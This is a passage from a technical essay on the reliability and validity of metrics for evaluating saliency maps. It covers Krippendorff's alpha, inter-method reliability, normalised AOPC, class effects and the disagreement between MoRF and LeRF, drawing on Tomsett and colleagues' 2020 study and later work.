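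They also give 99.9% confidence intervals, estimated by bootstrapping (drawing new samples from the data 10,000 times and recalculating alpha each time). The intervals are narrow, with every limit within 0.03 of its estimate. For MoRF with 100 pixels and mean replacement, for example, the interval is 0.35 to 0.39 without edge detection. Even the lowest interval, for F, is 0.03 to 0.05, which excludes zero, so there is some agreement under every metric. Hayes and Krippendorff, however, judge agreement by whether it is close enough to perfect for the data's intended use, and consider it irrelevant whether it exceeds chance.

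The intervals are narrow because there are so many images. They do not cover the effect of choosing other methods or another network.

### More pixels, more agreement

Alpha rises with the number of pixels replaced in every AOPC column. With mean replacement and the four real methods, increasing the number of pixels from 20 to 100 nearly doubles alpha under MoRF and nearly quadruples it under LeRF. Two studies that report AOPC but replace different numbers of pixels may therefore be using metrics of quite different reliability.

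The paper does not explain the rise, but the network's confidence may contribute to it. The network gave its predicted class a probability of at least 0.99 on 59% of the test images. When a network is that confident, replacing a few pixels may hardly change the output, and the ranking of the methods then depends on tiny differences. Replacing more pixels produces larger drops and makes the differences easier to see. Later stopping points also average over more steps, so an unusual response to any one pixel affects the score less.

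Under MoRF, the gains in alpha shrink from 0.08 for the first 20 additional pixels to 0.03 for the last 20. Under LeRF, they are still 0.04 at the end, so alpha would probably have continued to rise past 100 pixels. However, replacing more pixels makes the image less like anything the network saw in training, which is why Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15% of the pixels.

### The choice of substitute

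With the four real methods and 100 pixels, replacing pixels with random colours instead of the dataset mean cuts alpha under MoRF from 0.37 to 0.13. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the randomness of the colours. Random colours add noise to each score, and two methods that replace the same pixel at different steps may be given different colours for it.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because under LeRF random colours *raise* alpha. The paper calls this increase difficult to understand at 20 and 40 pixels, but it persists at every stopping point, and the confidence intervals still do not overlap at 100 pixels. For F, random colours lower alpha from 0.18 to 0.10 when the ranking includes edge detection, and raise it from 0.04 to 0.09 when it does not.

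The choice of replacement pixels may also change how far apart the methods score. Mean replacement does little to a large patch of uniform colour, and along an edge it changes the contrast without removing the edge. Random colours destroy edges better, and Tomsett and colleagues found that they improved the MoRF scores of deep Taylor decomposition, which had done poorly with the mean. If this brought the weaker methods closer to the stronger ones, alpha would fall, because smaller differences between methods are harder to measure reliably. Under LeRF, the first pixels removed often lie in patches of uniform colour. Mean replacement may change the output too little there to separate the methods, whereas random colours produce larger drops. This would fit the pattern under both MoRF and LeRF, but nobody has tested it on these data.

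### What edge detection does to alpha

For MoRF with 100 pixels and mean replacement, including the edge detection baseline raises alpha from 0.37 to 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues explain that this baseline usually ranks low under MoRF, so its rank varies less between images than the ranks of the real methods.

This effect could have nearly doubled alpha. With four methods and an alpha of 0.37, observed disagreement ($D_o$) is 1.575 and chance disagreement is 2.5. A fifth method that comes last on every image adds no disagreement of its own, so averaging over five methods instead of four reduces $D_o$ to 1.26. Chance disagreement rises to 4, because ranks from 1 to 5 can be further apart. Alpha becomes 1 − 1.26 / 4, or 0.685.

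A baseline that ranked last on every image would have raised this metric's alpha above the 0.65 that Tomsett and colleagues use as a benchmark, without changing how the real methods rank on each image. If the baseline's rank were instead random on each image, alpha would fall to about 0.27. The actual 0.48 is roughly halfway between these extremes, so edge detection must have beaten at least one real method on many images.

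Under LeRF, including the edge-detection baseline makes almost no difference to alpha. With mean replacement, alpha changes by no more than 0.01 at any stopping point. With random colours, alpha is slightly lower when edge detection is included at every point except the last, where the two values are equal. This is an exception to the authors' general statement that the baseline produces higher values. Edge detection was one of the two best performers under LeRF on average, but if it had come first on every image, alpha at 100 pixels with mean replacement would have risen from 0.23 to about 0.62 rather than to 0.24.

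Any report of alpha therefore has to name the methods in the set.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that a low alpha has no strict definition, but write that values below 0.65 "are often considered" to indicate unreliability. They give no source for the figure, which is probably rounded from Krippendorff's 0.667.

Krippendorff usually advises content analysts to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, lists sample sizes for three minimum acceptable alphas, 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900, which it takes from the 2019 edition of his textbook. The 0.80 threshold goes back to the 1980 edition, which based it on the observation that, in practice, correlations between hand-coded variables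 tended not to be statistically significant when the variables' reliability was below 0.80.

That reason does not apply to saliency metrics. Whether a correlation is significant depends on the sample size, and with 10,000 images even the tiny agreement under F is clearly distinguishable from zero. Hayes and Krippendorff let the minimum acceptable alpha depend on the research problem. In their newspaper example, they calculate that the true alpha has about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and a 95% chance of being below 0.80, so whether the ratings are good enough depends on which minimum the problem requires.

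The thresholds have nevertheless spread well beyond content analysis. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) urged computational linguists to adopt content analysts' approach to reliability, and the field took up the rule of thumb along with the statistics. Artstein and Poesio's later survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argues that coefficients like alpha, which weight some disagreements more heavily than others, suit many of the field's tasks but are even harder to interpret. Alpha on ranks is one such coefficient. Other scales are more lenient. On the one Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 for kappa, a related statistic, 0.48 counts as "moderate" agreement.

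Researchers now also apply the cut-offs to non-human raters. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three language models judge the same machine-written summaries three times each, with the same instructions. The models' alphas for self-agreement were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared these values with 0.80, which they call the commonly accepted threshold. A strict standard is reasonable here because the summary does not change between runs, so any change in the verdict is an error.

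### Do rules for human coders suit images?

Images are in a different position. Hayes and Krippendorff list conditions that data must meet before any coefficient can measure their reliability:

- The coders follow common instructions and work independently of one another.
- The coders are common enough that one could find others like them.
- The units are independent of each other and are at least roughly a random sample of the units to which the conclusion will apply.

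The images in the 2020 experiment meet the conditions for coders fairly well. The metric works as a common set of instructions, one image's scores do not influence another's, and there are plenty of similar photographs.

The saliency methods do not meet the conditions for units. The four in the 2020 experiment were chosen deliberately rather than sampled at random, and some of them are related. For example, gradient × input is equivalent on the experiment's network to one form of relevance propagation, and deep Taylor decomposition belongs to the same family. In content analysis, a researcher can estimate alpha on a sample of articles and then trust the coders to code the rest, but an alpha from four chosen methods gives no comparable assurance about a fifth.

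The cut-offs also assume that disagreement is a correctable fault. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff describes reliability in terms of coders who follow agreed instructions. If they disagree, the researcher can clarify the instructions or retrain the coders. Images can't be corrected in this way, and if some methods suit some images better, even a perfect metric would have an alpha below 1. Nobody knows how far below, so 0.65 cannot serve as a pass mark for the metric.

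The 2020 values are low, by any of Krippendorff's standards, for predicting how the methods will rank on future images. But the share of images favouring each method is more informative here than a threshold. With only two methods, an alpha cut-off of 0.65 would require about 90 of every 100 images to favour the same one. Eighty might be enough for someone choosing a single method, while even 90 might be too few for someone who will act on each individual map. The ranking of the methods' average scores can also be stable when alpha is low, because averages over thousands of images can be very precise.

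### One number for the whole test set

A single coefficient such as alpha can also hide differences in item difficulty and between annotators, as Artstein shows in a chapter on annotator agreement. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a coding scheme.

The 2020 results hint at such a pattern. Under LeRF, gradient × input and SHAP, the two methods that assign negative relevance, did worse over the whole test set than replacing pixels in a random order. But they did better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. They may therefore tend to rank low on images that the network classifies confidently and higher on the rest. If so, part of the disagreement under LeRF would be systematic, and alpha would be higher within each group than in the whole test set.

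Tomsett and colleagues do not report alpha by confidence or by class, though they could have calculated it from the scores they already had. If alpha were much higher within these groups than across all images, a user could choose a method for each group instead of giving up on the metric. If it stayed low, noise would be a more likely explanation for the disagreement, although the images might still differ in some other way.

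### Fourteen methods and eight datasets

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the 2020 analysis on a much larger scale, with 14 saliency methods and eight datasets:

| Datasets | Image size | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | 28 × 28, greyscale | Small CNN with two convolutional layers |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 |
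| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 |

They scored the maps of 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. The methods included several versions of the gradient, two versions of SHAP, as well as Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image are removed. Using fewer images makes the estimate of alpha less precise, though it does not in itself raise or lower alpha. Other things being equal, the sampling error with 256 images is about six times as large as with 10,000.

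The study also covered many more metrics. Besides deletion and insertion in both orders, it included versions that remove whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, and metrics that count how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. It used Sensitivity-n in its original form and in a new one, Seg-Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of segments. It also included Infidelity, which compares the change in output after a perturbation with the change the map implies, and Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, not how faithful the map is.

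Impact Coverage instead adds an adversarial patch to the image, a small pattern designed to make the network change its answer, and measures how well the pixels rated most relevant coincide with the patch. If the attack succeeds, the network was presumably responding to the patch, which provides at least a partial ground truth. The authors could construct such patches only for the three datasets of large images.

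Most metrics had a low alpha, as in 2020, so the earlier result was not specific to one small network. Most had their highest alpha on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Impact Coverage had the highest values, while insertion in either order scored much lower than the other metrics on almost every dataset. Seg-Sensitivity-n was more consistent than the original Sensitivity-n on large images. No group of metrics was best on every dataset, and a metric's alpha on one dataset was a poor predictor of its alpha on another.

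Many of the 14 methods were closely related, but near-ties among them cannot explain the low alpha values. If the methods formed two families of seven, with one family always ranked above the other and the order within each completely random, alpha would still be about 0.75.

The better results on MNIST and FashionMNIST may be due to their centred objects and plain backgrounds, which could make the images more alike as "raters". These datasets were also tested with a simpler network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network. Image size does not explain the results. CIFAR-10 images have only about 30% more pixels than MNIST images, and Gevaert and colleagues found no further pattern between 32 × 32 images and 224 × 224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels.

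The high alpha of Impact Coverage is probably due in part to large differences between the methods, which make their ranking more consistent from image to image. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that perturbs the input, clearly outperformed the others on this metric. Both produce coarse maps that mark whole regions, and such maps can cover a compact patch more easily than maps of scattered pixels can. The high alpha does not establish whether these two methods are also the most faithful on ordinary images, which have no patch.

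### Two results that differ from 2020

Gevaert and colleagues found that alpha was generally similar for different substitutes, whereas Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that random colours reduced it by almost two-thirds under MoRF. The two groups may have defined "random" differently. Tomsett and colleagues drew from the full range of colours. Gevaert and colleagues drew values between 0 and 1, apparently on a scale where 0 is the dataset mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so their random pixels would have been much closer to the mean.

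They also measured the network's output by the raw class score (the "logit") instead of the probability. A probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise and may be slow to fall, while the raw score has no upper limit. This could affect how well a metric separates the methods on images the network classifies with high confidence. Because the studies also used different networks and methods, their values for CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable.

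The second difference is in what counts as an acceptable alpha. In a demonstration on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3, less than half of the 0.65 cited in 2020. They used this cutoff to narrow down a list of metrics and did not present it as a general threshold. Under the same cutoff, MoRF with mean replacement would have passed in 2020 from 60 pixels onwards, and all the other versions would have failed when applied to the four real methods.

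Gevaert and colleagues also compared two methods directly by counting the images on which each scored better. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image, and DeepSHAP is an extension of it that takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images under most metrics, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.04 to 0.36 for this pair. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of the images under almost every metric. Even high agreement among the images of one dataset is therefore no evidence that the same method will score better on another.

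## Agreement between saliency methods on which images score well

Alpha compares the ranking of the methods from image to image. Inter-method reliability instead measures whether the images that score well under one method also score well under the others. For $m$ methods, it is the mean of Spearman's rho over all pairs of methods:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho(s_a,s_b)$$

The list $s_a$ contains one score per image for method $a$'s maps. Four methods make six pairs, and adding edge detection makes four more.

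### A five-image example

Suppose that AOPC under MoRF gives three methods the scores below. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class before any perturbation.

| Image | Confidence | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

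The scores of A and B both fall from each image to the next, so their rho is 1. C ranks images 1 and 2 in the opposite order, so its ranks differ from A's by one place on those two images and match on the rest. The squared differences sum to 2, which gives a rho of 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24), or 0.90. C has the same rho with B. The inter-method reliability is the mean of 1, 0.90 and 0.90, which is 0.93.

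### The 2020 values

Tomsett and colleagues report that, without edge detection, this coefficient was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC under MoRF and between 0.13 and 0.18 for F. The highest value came from replacing 100 pixels with the dataset mean, and the lowest from F with random colours. They give no range for LeRF, but its correlations were lower than those for MoRF.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rho of 0.67 means that, of two images drawn at random, the one with the higher score for SHAP also has the higher score for another method about 74% of the time. A rho of 0.47 corresponds to 66%, and the values for F correspond to 54% to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

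The version of MoRF with an inter-method reliability of 0.67 had an alpha of only 0.37. Both coefficients count variation specific to one method on one image as error, but alpha measures the differences between methods relative to this error, while inter-method reliability measures the differences between images relative to it. If both coefficients are shares of variance, which is only approximately true for ranks, the variance between methods was about 0.6 times the error variance (0.37 / 0.63), and the variance between images was about 2.0 times the error variance (0.67 / 0.33). The choice of image therefore affected the scores much more than the choice of method.

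The choice of replacement pixels also affected agreement between methods much less than it affected alpha. Random colours cut MoRF's alpha at 100 pixels from 0.37 to 0.13, but no version of MoRF had an inter-method value below 0.47. By the same rough calculation, mean replacement gave about 3.5 times as much variance between images as between methods, and random colours gave at least 6 times as much. Extra noise alone would not have changed this ratio, so random colours seem to have brought the methods' scores closer together, and may also have made them noisier.

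### Confidence and fragility

The methods could agree on which images score well because some images are harder to explain. But an image can also raise or lower every method's score for reasons unrelated to how faithful the maps are.

The simplest reason is that AOPC cannot exceed the classifier's initial confidence, because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the example, no map of image 5 could score above 0.20, while a mediocre map of image 1 could easily do so.

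This ceiling cannot explain all of the agreement in 2020, because most images had an initial confidence above 0.99 and therefore nearly the same ceiling. These images may still have differed greatly in how easily a perturbation could lower the output. A perturbation that divides the odds by 99 reduces a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) to 0.50, but reduces a probability of 0.999999 (odds of about a million to 1) only to 0.9999. The AOPC scores of two such images will be far apart whichever method produced the maps.

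F is less affected by this problem because it is a correlation within one image, so halving every drop in that image leaves it unchanged. This may partly explain why the methods agreed much less under F than under AOPC. Noise from testing only 100 pixels per image may also contribute, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Normalising AOPC

One way to deal with the ceiling is to correct AOPC for the initial confidence. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) divide each drop by the original output, so that the score is the average proportion of confidence lost:

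$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{f(x^{(k)})}{f(x)}\right)$$

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), Cai and co-authors describe normalisation as a later extension of AOPC, meant to make the score less sensitive to the original confidence. Applied to the five images above, the correction amounts to dividing each score by the confidence (ignoring the small difference between $L$ and $L+1$):

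| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The three values of rho are now 0, −0.10 and 0.10, so inter-method reliability has fallen from 0.93 to zero, which means all of the agreement came from the confidence. Alpha is 0.81 in both tables because dividing all the scores for an image by the same number does not change their order.

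Dividing by the confidence does not remove differences in fragility, meaning how easily deleting any pixels lowers the output. This effect can be large. When Cai and Wunder replaced deleted pixels in ImageNet photographs with random values, deleting in a random order gave a normalised AOPC of 0.74, while the six saliency methods they tested scored between 0.73 and 0.92. Random deletion alone would have produced most of each score. When they used a blurred copy of the image instead, random deletion scored only 0.40.

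A random order can also serve as a control for each image. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random orders on every image, and the average of these is a direct measure of its fragility. A partial correlation then gives the agreement between two methods that remains once this measure is held constant:

$$\rho_{ab\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{az}\,\rho_{bz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{az}^2)(1-\rho_{bz}^2)}}$$

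Here $z$ is the random-order score. Suppose two methods correlate at 0.67. If each correlates at 0.80 with the random-order score, their partial correlation is only 0.08, and fragility explains nearly all of their agreement. If each correlates at 0.50 with it, the partial correlation is 0.56. The 2020 paper does not report this calculation.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, go further and correct for the range of scores that any deletion order could achieve. They illustrate the problem with two models that each output 1.0 as the weighted sum of four features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The weights are the correct relevances, so they form a perfect saliency map for each model. Yet AOPC under MoRF is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second model relies mostly on one feature and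 its output falls sooner. The same can happen with two images in one network if the evidence is spread out in one image and concentrated in the other.

Their remedy is to search for the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could produce for that model and input, and to rescale the score:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The possible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for the first model and 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so both perfect maps now score 1. Edin and colleagues tested the method on language models, where the ranges also varied from text to text. The highest possible score was typically around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on the model.

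Rescaling cannot change the order of the methods on any single input, but it can change their average order because it weights the inputs differently. In the experiments, it mostly preserved the average ranking of methods within a model. Rank correlations between the original and rescaled results were 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, compared with 0.25 to 1.0 for models.

Searching every order is possible only for the shortest inputs, so Edin and colleagues keep a few of the best partial orders at each step and extend those. Even with five partial orders and 100 replacements, a CIFAR-10 image would need nearly a million classifier runs, compared with about 100 for an ordinary AOPC score.

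### Class as a shared cause

Tomsett and colleagues found that scores under every metric depended on the class of the image. Frogs generally had better MoRF scores, worse LeRF scores and better F scores than other classes. A better MoRF score and a worse LeRF score both mean a higher AOPC, so the output for frogs fell further whether the most or the least relevant pixels were perturbed first. This suggests that frog images were easier to disrupt. The better F scores, which do not depend on the overall size of the drops, suggest that the saliency maps for frogs may also have been more faithful. They left the causes to future work.

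Even one unusual class can produce a noticeable correlation. Suppose two methods' scores are unrelated within every class, but frogs, a tenth of the images, score two standard deviations higher than the rest under both. The Pearson correlation over the whole dataset is then 0.26, higher than any of the published values for F.

Baer, Grau and colleagues examined class effects in time series classifiers, where a map assigns a relevance to each point in time, in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025). They used the degradation score, which is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so any effect that deletion has regardless of order cancels out. On the two-class dataset FordB, three methods (integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, and occlusion) scored consistently higher on one class, while their scores for the other clustered around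 zero. Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate the values substituted for deleted points with a particular class, so inserting them could support a prediction instead of weakening it. They think the same may happen in computer vision.

Two simpler gradient methods scored mostly below zero on the class where the other three did well, and around zero on the other class. Image class, as a shared cause, would therefore raise the correlations within each group of methods and lower those between the groups. Averaging over all pairs of methods would hide this pattern, so the individual correlations are worth reporting alongside the mean.

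Higher scores for one class need not mean better maps. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, used eight two-class datasets made by adding a known pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, to random noise. The pattern was stronger or longer in one class. Maps for that class located the pattern better in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. Within each class, the correlation between the degradation score and how well a map located the pattern was between −0.18 and 0.29. The known pattern is an imperfect standard, because a classifier may need only part of it, such as the moment when the level changes. Still, a metric that varies with class in this way could have high inter-method reliability and yet identify the wrong class as harder to explain.

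### Perfect agreement from a useless metric

A metric that ignored the saliency map and returned the classifier's confidence would have perfect inter-method reliability. It would give every method the same score on a given image, so all methods would rank the images identically and every rho would be 1. Yet the metric could not distinguish SHAP from edge detection or from a map of random numbers.

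In the opposite case, a metric ranks the methods identically on every image but has an inter-method reliability of zero. Suppose SHAP scores 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64 on four images, and sensitivity analysis scores 0.22, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.23. SHAP scores much higher on every image, so alpha is 1, but rho between the two lists is 0. Each method's scores barely differ between images, and the small differences follow no common pattern.

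### When the coefficient is worth having

Inter-method reliability matters for finding hard images or classes, which is the use Fresz and colleagues have in mind. When reliability is as low as it is for F, a low score under SHAP barely helps predict the score under another method.

High agreement between saliency methods needs further analysis, because the low-scoring images may simply be those where the network has low confidence or its output is hard to change. Normalising the scores, comparing them with random deletion and calculating the correlations within each class would show how much agreement remains. Fresz and colleagues add that a low score can come from a good network with an unfaithful map or from a poor network with a faithful one, so the network's accuracy on those images also needs checking.

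The coefficient does not help in choosing a saliency method, because that choice depends on the difference between two methods' scores on the same image, and subtracting one score from the other removes anything the image adds to both. MoRF's coefficient of 0.67 is therefore no reason to trust the metric for choosing a method, and its alpha of 0.37 is more relevant.

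## Agreement between metrics that claim to measure the same thing

If MoRF, LeRF and F all measure faithfulness, a map that scores well under one should score well under the others. Tomsett and colleagues checked this by computing Spearman's rho between two metrics' scores for the same method's maps, which they call internal consistency.

### One test or several

Coefficient alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency in psychology, is also known as Cronbach's alpha. For a test with $J$ questions, it compares the variances of the single questions, $\sigma_j^2$, with the variance of the total score:

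$$\alpha_C=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

If three questions each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, their total has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. If the questions were uncorrelated, the total would have a variance of 3 and alpha would be 0.

The formula assumes that adding up the parts makes sense, as it does for questions on one exam. Researchers don't add MoRF to F, which is another reason to treat their correlation as evidence about convergent validity rather than reliability. This distinction affects how to respond to a low value. A test author with a low Cronbach's alpha can write more questions or drop the bad ones, but someone whose two metrics disagree has to find out whether the metrics are noisy or measure different things.

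### The multitrait-multimethod table

Two instruments can also agree for the wrong reason. If pupils fill in one questionnaire on anxiety and another on shyness, the scores may correlate partly because some pupils tick extreme answers whatever the question. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that exposes this. It requires at least two attributes ("traits"), each measured by at least two methods. Here is an invented example:

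| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Shyness, questionnaire | Anxiety, teacher | Shyness, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.90 | | | |
| Shyness, questionnaire | 0.40 | 0.88 | | |
| Anxiety, teacher | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.85 | |
| Shyness, teacher | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The diagonal shows the reliability of each measure. Questionnaire scores and teacher ratings correlate fairly well for anxiety (0.60) and shyness (0.58), which is convergent validity. These correlations are also higher than those between different traits, even traits measured by the same method (0.40 and 0.45), which is divergent validity. If the correlation between the anxiety and shyness questionnaires had been 0.70 instead of 0.40, the questionnaires would have been measuring answering style more than either trait.

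Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built such a table for a different kind of explanation. A concept here is a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to some pattern in text, such as words for compass directions. They took 200 concepts from a small language model, half of them single neurons and half found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split a model's activity into simpler parts). Their two traits were faithfulness and readability. They measured faithfulness by how much the model's output changes when the concept is removed or slightly strengthened, and readability by the similarity in meaning among the words that most activate the concept.

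The researchers checked reliability before validity. They computed each measure on ten batches of text, used Cronbach's alpha to test whether the batches agreed about the concepts, and repeated the measurements to see whether the results stayed the same. Four measures scored below the required minimum of 0.90 on at least one of these checks, which left six measures of faithfulness and four of readability.

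The faithfulness measures correlated with one another at a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 on average, and with the readability measures at 0.0 to 0.3. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.5 means that two faithfulness measures put about 75% of pairs of concepts in the same order.

The table is weaker evidence than a full Campbell and Fiske design would give, because no procedure in it measures both traits. The faithfulness measures all alter the model's activity and the readability measures all compare words, so part of the agreement within each group may come from the shared procedure. Faithfulness measures agreed more when they used the same kind of alteration or measured the change in output the same way, which supports this explanation.

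Li and colleagues also compared their readability measures with ratings by three people. The best automatic measures had Spearman correlations with these ratings of 0.70 for the words that activate a concept and 0.80 for the words that the concept makes more likely. Faithfulness has no such outside standard, so evaluating its metrics depends more on whether they agree with each other.

### The 2020 correlations and their signs

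Tomsett and colleagues published correlations for four pairs of metrics, using AOPC after 100 replacements and the dataset mean as the substitute unless stated otherwise:

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detection | Sign that means agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 | Positive |
| F and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 | Negative |
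| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 | Negative |
| MoRF, random colours and mean | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 | Positive |

The last column is not in the paper, but the table is easy to misread without it. A high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so two metrics that agreed about faithfulness would have a *negative* correlation if one of them is LeRF. The paper does not mention reversing any scores. It also reports that frog images had a high AOPC in both orders, which suggests that the scores are raw, because such images produce a positive raw correlation between MoRF and LeRF.

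Read this way, the second row shows weak agreement. Tomsett and colleagues write that F is "in fact slightly anti-correlated" with LeRF, as if this were worse than its weak correlation with MoRF, but faithful maps should produce a negative correlation here. The real conflict is in the third row. For SHAP, a raw correlation of 0.77 means that if one of two images scores better on MoRF, the other scores better on LeRF about 79% of the time (assuming roughly normal scores). Tomsett and colleagues are still right that the metrics do not all measure the same quantity, and for MoRF and LeRF the evidence is stronger than their wording suggests.

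Treating the image ranks from F, MoRF and LeRF (reversed so that high is good) as three questions on one test gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.25 for deep Taylor decomposition, 0.15 for sensitivity, −0.34 for gradient × input and −1.24 for SHAP. A negative alpha means that the ranks cancel each other out when added, so an overall faithfulness score made from them would be close to useless.

### Why MoRF and LeRF conflict over single images

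The conflict has a fairly simple source. Write the two AOPC scores of a map as

$$\mathrm{MoRF}=g+h,\qquad \mathrm{LeRF}=g-h$$

where $g$ is their average and $h$ is half the gap between them. The average shows how far the output falls whichever pixels go first, which is mostly the fragility of the image. The gap shows how much the order matters, which is what the saliency map is responsible for. If MoRF and LeRF scores are equally spread out, their correlation is

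$$\frac{\sigma_g^2-\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2}$$

so it is positive whenever images differ more in $g$ than in $h$. Applied roughly to SHAP's 0.77, the formula gives 7.7 times as much variance in $g$ as in $h$. For deep Taylor decomposition the ratio is about 1.4.

Much of what MoRF and LeRF measure about a SHAP map is therefore a shared factor other than faithfulness. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the effect of the shared method outweighs that of the trait. The "degradation score" from the work on time series removes the shared part by subtraction, and the gap $h$ is half that score.

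The correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between two versions of MoRF, in the last row of the table, are suspect for the same reason. Tomsett and colleagues expected them to be high because both versions replace the same pixels. Yet edge detection, which ignores the network, has a correlation of 0.57, almost as high as that of deep Taylor decomposition. An edge map may happen to suit the network better on some images than on others, but a likelier explanation is that fragile images score high under both versions, whatever the map.

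### The reversal of the overall ranking

MoRF and LeRF also rank different saliency methods best on average. Under MoRF, gradient × input comes first with mean replacement and SHAP with random colours. Under LeRF, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition do best with either substitute, SHAP is third and gradient × input is last. SHAP beats gradient × input under LeRF and under MoRF with random colours, so the two metrics' rankings are not exact opposites.

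Random error cannot explain this, because the averages cover 10,000 images and their 95% confidence intervals are barely visible on the published curves. Each order must systematically favour different methods, and Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes.

One explanation for disagreement between LeRF and MoRF is that LeRF favours maps that look like edge detection. Such maps give little relevance to large areas of one colour, where mean replacement removes little that the classifier could use, so the output stays high. MoRF puts the same maps at a disadvantage because mean replacement leaves edges in place. Replacing pixels with random colours instead raised the MoRF scores of both edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition.

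The other cause is negative relevance. In a map with relevances of 5, 3, 0 and −2, LeRF removes the pixel with −2 first, although the pixel rated as irrelevant is the one with 0. For SHAP and gradient × input, LeRF therefore begins by removing supposed evidence *against* the class, which should raise the output. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.99, the output has almost no room to rise, and any damage from the replacement itself can only lower it. This fits the earlier finding that both methods beat a random order only on images the classifier was less confident about.

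Sensitivity analysis and deep Taylor decomposition never assign negative relevance, so for these methods LeRF tests whether the pixels rated near zero can be removed without harming the prediction. LeRF tests something different for signed maps, so its scores for signed and unsigned maps are not directly comparable, even without noise.

### Fourteen methods, and the signs again

Gevaert and colleagues computed the same kind of correlation for their larger set of metrics and averaged it over their 14 saliency methods. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations, and the patterns were similar on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Metrics that remove whole segments of an image agreed better with their pixel-by-pixel counterparts when the images were small, as expected, since a segment of a small image contains only a few pixels.

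They also found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of a metric and concluded that the two are largely redundant. They do not state whether they reversed any scores first, which affects what the negative sign means. Their deletion metric records the average output instead of the average drop, so a low score is good under MoRF and a high score is good under LeRF. If they did not reverse the scores, a negative correlation would mean that the two versions agree, which is the opposite of the 2020 result.

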